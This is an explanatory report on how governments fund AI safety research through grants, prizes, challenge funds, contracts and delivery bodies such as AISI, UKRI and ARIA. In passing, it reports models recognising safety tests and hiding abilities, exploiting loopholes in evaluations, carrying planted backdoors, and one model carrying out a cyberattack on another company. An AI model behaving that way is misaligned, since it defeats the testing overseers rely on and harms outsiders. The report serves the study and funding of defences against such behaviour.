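# Government partnerships with industry and universities for AI safety research: grants, competitions and delivery arrangements

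## Why governments fund AI safety research with partners

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), testing what systems can do, security, and helping society withstand harm. Governments seldom do all of this research themselves. They pay universities, non-profits and companies to do it, and increasingly pool public money with cash and computing power from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most advanced models.

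### What the research covers

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divides this research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is, for instance by testing whether a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and verifying that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. The document also uses the term for research on how economic and security institutions can adapt to AI. It excludes policy research and work that only makes AI more powerful.

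The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the harms from AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliability to loss of human control) and systemic risks (such as disruption of the labour market).

Three British programmes are examples of what governments fund. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), seeks mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will behave. In May 2024 the government offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from threats such as deepfakes and cyberattacks (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, 2024). In October 2026 it put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect disease outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

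### Why markets may supply too little

Developers already do a good deal of safety research, some of it for sound commercial reasons. Chatbots that invent facts annoy customers and keep banks from using them for important work, so a company that fixed the problem would win business. Trout (2025) uses this example in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* to argue that competition deals reasonably well with frequent, visible failures that cost customers money. The case for public funding rests on the safety research that developers lack a sound commercial reason to do.

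Part of the problem is that a developer that pays for safety research keeps only some of the benefit. Economists call the benefit that goes to others a spillover. As an invented example, suppose a method for telling whether a model is hiding its abilities would cost a developer £10 million and be worth £50 million to the industry and the public together. Competitors read the paper or hire the people who wrote it, and the developer keeps only £6 million of the benefit. It would lose £4 million on a project with a net benefit of £40 million. More generally, if B is the total benefit, C the cost and s the share of the benefit the developer keeps, society gains whenever B is larger than C, but the developer gains only when s × B is larger than C. Here s is 0.12, so a £10 million project has to be worth more than £83 million in total before the developer gains from it.

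Trout notes that spillovers are more common for intangible things such as algorithms than for machinery, and safety research is mostly intangible. Its costs are also fixed and up front. The £10 million is the same whether one company or ten use the method, and someone has to spend it before anyone knows whether the method works. This is the standard argument for public research grants in any field. It applies best to exploratory work that might fail altogether, and less well to small improvements on established techniques, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, which developers have refined at length on their own. Trout infers a shortage of exploratory work from these features of the research. The inference is reasonable, but it does not measure the shortage.

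Song and colleagues argue that some safety knowledge gives nobody much of a competitive edge, and that companies may find it in their interest to share it, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Sharing helps results spread once they exist, but it does less to settle who pays for the research.

AI companies can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Liability law is supposed to make companies pay for such damage, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the largest possible disasters weigh less in its decisions than they should. Preventing rare disasters also does little to attract customers. A start-up that is losing money and racing its rivals has more pressing things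 to spend on, and Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. In a survey of machine learning experts that Trout also cites, 70% wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey measured opinion rather than spending, but it also suggests that safety research gets too little attention.

### What each party holds

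AI developers have the models, the computing power to run large experiments on them, and many of the engineers who know how they work. Outside researchers can do some research on a public chatbot or a freely downloadable model, but they cannot look inside a developer's newest system unless the developer allows it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit expert testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector.

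Universities are independent because they do not sell the products they study. They also cover many disciplines. The Alignment Project, Britain's international grant fund for alignment research, invited applicants from fields as far apart as computer science and cognitive science, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Universities also teach students, and a field this young has to train most of the people it will need. They usually lack computing power, and the same fund offered up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services for experiments beyond ordinary academic resources.

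Governments can provide money and bring rivals together. The AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023 mandated the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Governments also have security knowledge that they cannot simply publish. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million, brings together the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, and invites industry to contribute funding, Security Matters reported.

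Philanthropic foundations are the remaining source of money and can act quickly. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

The organisation that funds a programme may be different from the delivery body, which takes in applications, organises reviews and manages awards. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government organisation that tests advanced AI and funds research on its risks, led the 2024 grants on protecting society. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, delivered the grants with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Companies often contribute in kind, giving computing credits, model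 access or staff time instead of cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists credits and model access from OpenAI, the same plus technical support from Anthropic, and research collaboration with Google DeepMind.

### The instruments

A funder can pay for research in several ways, which one example can illustrate. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In this example, a government wants a tool to detect when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

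A government grant pays for research that a university team has proposed, such as a three-year study of how AI models detect that they are being tested. The team does not guarantee a result, and it keeps the money if the idea fails.

Unlike a grant, an inducement prize is awarded after the work is done. The government publishes a goal, perhaps a detection rate on models the entrants have never seen, and promises £1 million to whoever best meets it. Entrants bear their own costs until the award, unless the organisers help with them.

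A challenge fund is a type of grant scheme, though people often confuse it with a prize. The funder sets the problem, applicants propose ways to tackle it, and the winners get money to do the work. In the example, the government would announce that it wants detection tools and then fund the ten best proposals. AISI's Challenge Fund works this way. It offered £5 million in total, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

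Under a staged contract, the government pays for research phase by phase and can stop between phases. It might hire four companies to design a detector, pay the best two to build prototypes, and fund one of those through a full trial. Grants can also be staged. UKRI initially gave two new general AI research labs about £8 million each and made the rest of their funding depend on an assessment in autumn 2026.

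In a purchase, the government buys a product or service that already exists, for example by licensing a working detector or paying a testing firm to run it.

### How much money there is

Public budgets vary widely, even between the two countries with the best-known institutes. AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026. HM Treasury added £120 million the following month, according to *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. As of July 2026, a bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from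 July 2026, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the figures in Mint imply nearly nine times.

Those sums pay largely for the institutes' own testing and research, and less money goes to others. Funding for the Alignment Project stood at £27 million in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That month, UKRI set out plans to spend £1.6 billion on all kinds of AI by the end of the decade, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

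Philanthropy has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than AISI's entire 2025 award at the exchange rate of the time. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a July digest whose numbers are often best guesses, also lists up to $100 million in 2026 from the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic and $30–40 million a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*), but AI safety is only one of the causes this covers.

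Totals like these depend heavily on what they include. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million, a fourteenth of the broader figure that the foundation (then Open Philanthropy) gave for that year.

Company spending is the hardest to measure. Contributions to public programmes are on record: £5.6 million from OpenAI to the Alignment Project in February 2026, and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Biosecurity Lab that October. But developers' internal spending on safety is unclear because, as Trout observes, safety work is difficult to separate from making a better product.

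### Should the developers pay for it themselves?

One objection to this funding is that taxpayers should not have to pay for research that makes AI developers' products safe. The developers create the risk and hope to profit from the technology, and some of them are among the richest companies in the world.

Trout proposes shifting more of the cost of safety research to developers. Governments would require them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers own together. Because the insurer would cover all of them, it would benefit from safety research whichever company used the results, which would reduce the spillover problem. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the idea, but acknowledges that an insurer has no reason to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its customers'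 existing products. Trout still calls public grants "essential" for exploratory research.

The stronger reply to the objection is that a developer that chooses the questions, runs the tests and decides what to publish cannot also be the independent check on its own product, however honest its staff. Transformer reported that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI, an outside tester, discovered. The developers accept part of this argument. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, said that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" (Computer Weekly, *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because it also benefits from research that others help to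 pay for.

Still, the reply is a reason to keep developers from controlling the research, not to excuse them from paying for it. A government could charge them a levy and let independent reviewers spend it. The Alignment Project is already a voluntary and much milder version of this, with about a fifth of its February 2026 total coming from OpenAI. Public control does not guarantee an independent check either. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Universities and non-profits that can publish without permission from a minister or a company offer some protection against that.

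## Choosing between grants, prizes, contracts and purchases

The best instrument for a piece of research depends mostly on whether the funder can specify success in advance, whether anyone can measure it, who can bear the cost of failure, and whether the funder knows who is best placed to do the work.

A prize needs a goal precise enough that entrants know what to achieve and losers cannot easily dispute the result. "Make AI systems honest" is too vague, but "Find 90% of the backdoors in these 50 models" would work. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to harmful behaviour. Grants need less precision, because reviewers judge a plan rather than a result.

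A goal can be clear but hard to measure. For example, a government can say that a model should behave the same way whether or not it is being watched, but any test of this involves watching the model. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and human entrants competing for £1 million will look for loopholes too. A funder that pays by test score has to accept the results even when the test is flawed, while one that pays for a study can read it and discount a misleading result.

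A large company can absorb the cost of losing a prize competition, but a university group usually cannot. A government that funds fifty projects through grants or research contracts can tolerate many of them failing.

A funder can approach researchers directly when it knows who can do the work, such as when only a few groups have a developer's permission to study the internals of its newest model. But the best person to find a new mathematical approach to alignment may never have worked on AI, and a prize or an open call can reach people the funder has never heard of.

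Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, build a grid based on how well the funder knows what it wants and how much of the risk it should share. They favour prizes when the funder knows its need but not the technology that would meet it, and has to take on some of the risk. They see grants as the likely choice when the objective is open and the funder shares the risk. A funder that knows both the need and the technology can order the product. The grid does not include measurement as a separate consideration. This hardly matters for one of their examples, the $10 million Ansari X Prize, which went to a craft that could carry a person to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, but it matters more in AI safety, where measurement is often the hardest part.

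### What the funder has to know

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and economists still start from that comparison. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, generally for 20 years. The inventor earns money by charging more than each copy costs to make, so some people who would benefit from the invention go without it. A prize avoids this effect because it pays the inventor a lump sum.

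Suppose a company could build a tool that monitors AI systems, and that extra copies cost nothing. Four customers would pay up to £1 million each and another six up to £300,000 each. With a patent, the company can sell four copies at £1 million and earn £4 million, or sell ten at £300,000 and earn £3 million. It charges £1 million, so the other six customers miss out on benefits worth £1.8 million. If the government pays a £4 million prize on condition that the company gives the tool away, the company earns the same amount and all ten customers get the tool. This may also benefit other people, since a customer without the tool can put them at risk.

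However, the government has to know that £4 million is about the right sum. It doesn't need to know this with a patent, because the company, which knows its costs and customers, decides whether the work is worth doing, and a useless invention earns nothing. A research contract lets the government choose how many teams to hire and avoid paying twice for the same work, but it demands the most of the government, which has to judge which projects justify their cost before the work starts. Wright therefore concludes that the choice depends on how much less the funder knows than the researchers do, and that patents tend to be best when the funder can't judge either value or cost. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of this literature, concludes that public rewards work best for inventions that are easy to define and have a high value to society.

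Patents are of little use for most AI safety research. Much of it produces findings, such as evidence that a training method makes models deceptive, and Brennan and colleagues point out that nobody can patent the mere idea of solving a problem. A patent on a useful safety technique would also discourage rival developers from adopting it. Wright's point about information still applies to the other instruments. An intelligence agency could set a sensible prize for a defence against a particular cyberattack, because it may understand the value of that defence better than any researcher. But few officials could estimate the value of a new theory of how AI models form goals.

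Brennan and colleagues also work out when a prize is worth offering. Let T be the probability that researchers would have done the work anyway, and D the extra value to the funder of this work over whatever they would have done instead. The funder should offer at most (1 − T) × D, less the cost of the risk it takes on. Researchers will take part only if the prize covers the cost of the work, the profit they could make on something else, and compensation for the risk that costs overrun. Suppose D is £20 million and T is 60%. The prize should be at most £8 million. If researchers need £7 million to take part, a prize could suit both sides. If T rises to 80%, the maximum falls to £4 million, which is too little to attract them.

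This range can be narrow in AI safety because the research that developers do anyway raises T, and the salaries they pay raise the minimum.

### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that nobody has made yet, or to subsidise its purchase. Brennan and colleagues describe a version that the economist Aidan Hollis proposed for new drugs. The funder publishes a technical profile of the product. A company whose product meets the profile sells it at a low price, and the funder pays a subsidy on each sale until a fixed fund runs out. The company must keep the price low afterwards.

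For a safety tool, the customer might pay £20,000 per licence and the government might add £80,000. A pot of £8 million would then cover 100 licences. The company has a strong reason to sell widely, because it earns £100,000 on each of those sales and can collect the subsidy only by finding customers. *Prizes vs Patents* treats a commitment of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines as the modern field test of the approach.

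This method is attractive for AI safety because a product must both meet the published profile and be something people want to use. A detector that produces too many false alarms for daily use could still score well in a competition and win a prize, but it would sell few licences. However, the company has to finance all the development itself, and the funder has to write a profile that will still make sense when the product is ready. A profile for a test of today's models could be out of date within a year. The method looks better suited to something like tamper-resistant hardware that lets inspectors check what a data centre's chips are doing, which will stay useful as models change. The method also needs enough customers, and only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, though many more use them.

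### How many teams a prize can support

Suppose a funder offers a prize of V and n teams enter, each spending c and each equally likely to win. Each team's winnings average V/n. A team that cares only about its average result will enter if V/n is at least c, so the prize supports at most V/c teams. A £4 million prize supports at most four teams that each spend £1 million. With a fifth team, each would spend £1 million for expected winnings of £800,000.

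In practice there may be fewer, because the calculation assumes that somebody is certain to win. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone reaches the goal, the expected winnings halve and the same prize supports two teams. The calculation also ignores risk. With four entrants, three lose £1 million each, and few start-ups or university groups could survive that. Other rewards can raise the number of teams. If publicity and experience are worth £500,000 to every entrant, the prize can support eight teams instead of four. Winners often keep the rights to their invention as well as the money, as 17 of the 21 prizes in a list compiled by Brennan and colleagues allowed.

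Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a research tournament, in which a fixed sum goes to the best entry, and found that each team makes less effort as the number of rivals grows, because extra work adds less to its chance of winning. A funder should therefore not simply try to attract as many teams as possible. Taylor also explains why a funder might want a tournament. Funders often cannot observe how hard researchers are working, or prove to a court how good their results are, which makes a contract difficult to enforce, but they can still promise a fixed sum to whoever does best. This is useful in AI safety, where judges may agree on which of five detectors is best without knowing what score would be good enough.

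Stage payments change who can afford to enter. Suppose the funder gives each of the four teams £500,000 at the start and reserves £2 million for the winner. The programme still costs £4 million and the teams still break even on average, but each unsuccessful team loses £500,000 instead of £1 million. The programme still supports four teams because its budget and their costs are unchanged.

To attract more teams with the same budget, the funder must eliminate most of them before the expensive work begins. If designing a tool costs £100,000 and building it costs £900,000, the funder could pay three finalists £900,000 each to build their designs and keep £1.3 million for the winner. An entrant then risks only £100,000, so thirteen teams can enter, each with a one in thirteen chance of £1.3 million. The funder spends £4 million and sees thirteen designs and three finished tools, whereas the simple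 prize would have produced four finished tools. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid teams before the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Elimination helps only if judges can tell which designs are promising.

Whether it is wasteful to fund several teams to work on one problem depends on how similar their methods are. Suppose four teams cost £1 million each and each has a 30% chance of success. If all four rely on the same idea, they succeed or fail together, so the overall chance stays at 30% and the £3 million spent on the extra teams is wasted. If their methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Each additional team still adds less than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points and the fourth about 10, so the fourth is worth funding only if success is worth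 roughly £10 million or more.

Entrants in a prize competition choose their own methods and may all pick the fashionable one, whereas a grant panel can deliberately fund a variety. In safety work, a second successful method can also add protection to the first. For example, if two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both.

### Long, flexible funding against short project grants

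In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into that project, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

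*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story and examines whether the terms of funding affect how often scientists take such gambles. It studies 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically funds scientists for five years and lets them choose their research. The first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

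HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so a simple comparison would mostly have shown that it picks good people. The researchers compared HHMI's scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI group's, and measured how each person's output changed over time. Removing people without a reasonable match left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others.

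HHMI funding increased the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics and published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. NIH reviewers gave their later applications worse scores. This fits the complaint that project panels dislike exploration, though the scientists may also have taken less care over their applications because they had other funding.

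The effect is so large that Nintil, a blog on science policy, called it "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. The selection committee may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn that the approach may not work outside a small elite, partly because HHMI's detailed feedback takes so much of senior scientists' time.

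The incentive should carry over to AI safety, since alignment researchers who will lose their funding after one failure have as much reason as biologists to avoid risky ideas. But the HHMI group began to outperform only four or five years after appointment, and by then the AI systems under study may be obsolete. Long grants therefore suit questions that will outlast current models, such as how to verify that a system is pursuing the goal its designers intended. The field is also young, so fewer researchers have the long track records HHMI relies on. A public funder could still copy some of HHMI's cheaper features, such as letting researchers change direction without permission and giving them notice before their funding ends.

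### Open topics against specified products

The funder also has to decide how narrowly to define the problem. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, examined this choice in the US Air Force's programme of research awards for small companies. Traditionally, the Air Force specified a particular product in each competition, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology the Air Force might need. The two kinds ran at the same time and used the same review process.

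Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many could win. Companies just above the cut-off were therefore very similar to those just below it, so a later difference between them probably came from the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

| Effect of winning on the chance of... | Open topic | Specified topic |
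|---|---|---|
| a later military contract outside the programme | up 11.4 percentage points | no positive effect |
| later venture capital investment | up 12 points | no positive effect |
| a later patent | up 8.9 points | no positive effect |
| further awards from the same kind of programme | no effect | up, on weaker evidence |

The open awards did better although they were smaller. They paid about $50,000 for three months' work, while the other awards paid $150,000 for nine months. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two approaches is more reliable than the exact figures.

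The open competitions also attracted different companies, more of them based in places like Silicon Valley, and this difference could have explained the result. But breadth seems to help even when the applicants are similar. Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied for a specified topic before applying for an open one, and found that an open award still raised their chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Among the specified topics, those that drew a wider range of proposals led to more and better patents.

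The likely reason is that companies knew of useful technologies that the Air Force did not know to ask for. AI safety funders have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because officials cannot keep up with every new technique. Funders running a challenge fund will probably learn more by asking for "ways to detect when a model is hiding its abilities" than by asking for a particular kind of detector.

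The Air Force case differs from most AI safety funding in two ways, though. First, the Pentagon is an enormous customer. An open award in 2019 was the first US government contract for Anduril, a military technology company that went on to win at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. No AI safety institute can offer the prospect of contracts that large. Second, venture capital and patents are signs of commercial promise, while public money is most necessary for safety work that has little commercial promise. The findings apply best to tools that companies could sell, such as security software, and only loosely to basic alignment research.

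A safety institute can still offer some follow-on business. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, show in a theoretical model that the best arrangement can combine a cash prize with a contract to put the idea into practice. The inventor gets an advantage in competing for the contract if the idea is valuable enough, and a handicap otherwise, because a good inventor may be a poor supplier. An institute could apply this by giving the winner of a detection prize the first chance to run the detector in the institute's tests.

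### What past prizes achieved

Advocates of prizes often cite the reward that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. According to *Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015), the clockmaker John Harrison, whom historians now credit with the solution, waited 47 years for payment, and it did not come from the board that ran the prize. Some of the people he had to deal with wanted to win the prize themselves, and nobody ever officially won it. It is also hard to know how much Parliament's prize contributed, because researchers had been working on the problem for more than a century before 1714, and Spain, Venice and Holland had already offered rewards without success.

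In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for making soda from salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a workable process but never received the money. A funder that fails to pay makes inventors doubt that its next prize is worth entering. In 1863 two American makers of billiard tables offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory. John Wesley Hyatt developed one and never received the prize, but he made far more from patents and companies. The people most likely to succeed may have better options than a prize, which leaves it to weaker entrants.

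Institutions that gave many prizes had trouble choosing goals for them. The French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry, founded in 1801, gave 9.3% of its awards in its first half-century for growing beet and making sugar, and 1.2% for locomotives. By 1820 it had offered 184,000 francs in prizes but paid out only 41.6%. Khan concludes that such administered rewards had several disadvantages, which might be inherent in any system that bypasses the market.

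That conclusion is too strong for a modern funder to adopt in full. Individual histories cannot show what would have happened without a prize, and some of the failures came from bad administration. Clear rules, judges with no stake in the result and money set aside in advance would have spared Harrison and Leblanc much of their trouble. Choosing the wrong goal is harder to fix, because officials have no prices to guide them.

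The Netflix Prize may be a better precedent for AI safety than the longitude prize. In 2009, Netflix paid $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. Entrants worked on software, and Netflix could measure their progress with a single number. Some safety problems can be scored this way, including finding software flaws or planted backdoors. Most alignment problems cannot yet, and a prize for them would risk rewarding whoever was best at satisfying the test rather than solving the problem. Where no good test exists, a funder can first give grants to develop one and then hold a competition that uses it.

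### Matching instruments to safety problems

The economists Maurer and Scotchmer argue that the ranking of funding mechanisms depends on the particular creative setting. The table applies this to common kinds of AI safety problem as a starting point, but a large programme may well need several mechanisms.

| Safety problem | Instrument | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New theories of how to align AI systems | Long, flexible grants | Nobody can specify the result, and university researchers cannot bear the cost of failure. The funder should expect some projects to come to nothing. |
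| Checking whether a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching | Grants to develop a reliable test, then perhaps a prize | The goal is clear, but current tests are easy to mislead. A prize now could reward models that merely pass. |
| A known threat with many possible remedies, such as fraud using deepfakes | Challenge fund with a broad topic | The funder understands the harm better than the technology, and applicants may know of remedies that it does not. |
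| Finding planted backdoors or software flaws | Prize, with stage payments for small teams | Judges can score entries on examples that the entrants have not seen, and the best team may be unknown to the funder. |
| Turning a promising method into a working system, as in ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Staged contract | The work is too expensive for most teams to finance, but the funder can check progress and stop after a bad phase. |
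| Studying a developer's newest model from the inside | Direct grant or contract | Few groups have the skills and the developer's permission, so an open competition would add delay and few candidates. |
| Equipment that many organisations will need for years, such as hardware for inspecting data centres | Advance market commitment | The funder can describe the product, and companies can finance its development if they are confident of sales. |
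| Routine testing with established methods | Purchase | The supplier has already paid for the development, and the funder can compare quality and price before it buys. |

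## Choosing who runs the programme

A government that has chosen a grant, a prize or a contract still needs an organisation to run it. The table compares the main options for AI safety research, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research outside medicine; the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity; and Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that manages donors' money for research.

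| Delivery body | Who picks the topics | Who picks the winners | Speed | Pay and buying rules | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry (AISI) | The unit, within ministers' priorities | The unit | Two to four months for an open call | Civil service rules, with exceptions for hiring and pay | A minister |
| Research council (UKRI, NSF) | The council sets broad areas and researchers propose projects | Mostly panels of other researchers | Often many months | Public-sector rules | Ministers and Parliament, or the president and Congress |
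| Agency with strong programme directors (ARIA, DARPA) | The programme director | The programme director | Fast once a programme exists | ARIA is exempt from procurement rules | A minister (ARIA) or the Defense Department (DARPA) |
| Charity acting for the state (CIFAR) | The charity, within its agreement with the government | The charity, with expert reviewers | Depends on the agreement | Its own | Its board and its funders |
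| Philanthropic intermediary (Renaissance Philanthropy) | The donor, or the fund that receives the money | The donor or the fund | Fast for payments | Its own | Its board and its donors |

### A unit inside a ministry

AISI's main advantage as a funder is that its staff test the most advanced models, often before release, so they can fund research on weaknesses they have seen themselves. An outside panel would have to rely on what developers publish. AISI is also fairly quick. Applications to the first round of its alignment fund opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* promised decisions between 5 and 19 November. That is eight to ten weeks after the deadline, for a call open to researchers in many countries and fields. Coefficient Giving's 12-day grant was much faster, but it involved one institute and no competition.

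Expertise of this kind is hard to get under normal civil service rules, which require fair and open competition for jobs. Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can allow exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. AISI approached it in 2024, and they piloted "class approvals", under which AISI could recruit a small number of people without open competition if the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. AISI reports regularly on how it uses these approvals, and the exceptions for senior posts are public. The Commission has since raised the number AISI may use and extended the method to other organisations.

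The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a technical allowance to pay more than the pay scales permit. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. The top level consists of £74,605 in base salary and £70,395 in allowance. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so the allowance costs the government less than an equal rise in salary would. A ministry can therefore compete for specialists to some extent, but only with special permission, which a later government could withdraw.

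AISI's budget is also more secure than most government teams' budgets. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent ministry, allocated it £240 million for the spending period ending in 2029/30, according to DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That averages £60 million a year over the four years from April 2026, slightly less than the £66 million that AISI gives as its annual funding. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards. If AISI spends it over the same four years, its average annual budget will rise to £90 million.

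AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the increase followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies may value competent testing because it can spare them an embarrassing release. They may also prefer a well-funded AISI, which cannot give them orders, to a regulator that could.

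### Research councils

UKRI is far larger than any safety institute. DSIT has allocated it more than £38 billion up to 2029/30. The UKRI strategy for AI names broad areas, such as explainable AI (systems whose reasoning people can follow) and human-in-the-loop systems (in which a person checks or approves what the AI does). Researchers then propose projects, and panels of other researchers rank them. Under a long-standing British convention, the Haldane principle, ministers set the overall budget but leave the choice of individual projects to experts.

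Running the programme through a research council protects researchers well from political pressure and from companies. A council already has the staff, reviewers and standard agreements with universities that a new institute would have to build. But safety has to compete with every other AI topic for the council's attention, and the best-qualified reviewers in a small field are often also applicants or employees of AI developers. Panels may also be wary of unusual ideas, as the HHMI study suggested. Councils can still adjust a programme when they see good applications. UKRI, for example, planned to fund one general AI research lab with £40 million, then decided to fund two with up to £60 million.

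The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), to fund university research on the safety of systems built with machine learning. The first awards, made that October, totalled $10.9 million. NSF ran the competition, so Open Philanthropy could fund research at universities across the country without organising its own peer review.

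The Trump administration then asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57% for fiscal 2026. The bill that House and Senate negotiators released in January 2026 instead gave the agency $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. NSF has defenders in both parties, but a safety programme worth a few million dollars has much less protection because the agency can let it lapse without a vote in Congress. A foundation that co-funds such a programme should ask for a commitment to later rounds before it pays for the first.

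### Agencies with strong programme directors

ARIA gives individual programme directors much more power. They choose a problem and commission projects to solve it, an arrangement copied from DARPA. Someone with an unusual proposal needs to convince one well-informed person rather than most of a panel, and that person can shift money quickly when results disappoint, as ARIA did partway through Safeguarded AI. The risk is that a director's mistaken theory can shape an entire programme. The British legislation that created ARIA allows for this risk, and its official *Explanatory Notes* (2022) describe one section as covering "tolerance to failure". ARIA's budget is due to rise from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029/30, so a single director's judgement could matter a good deal.

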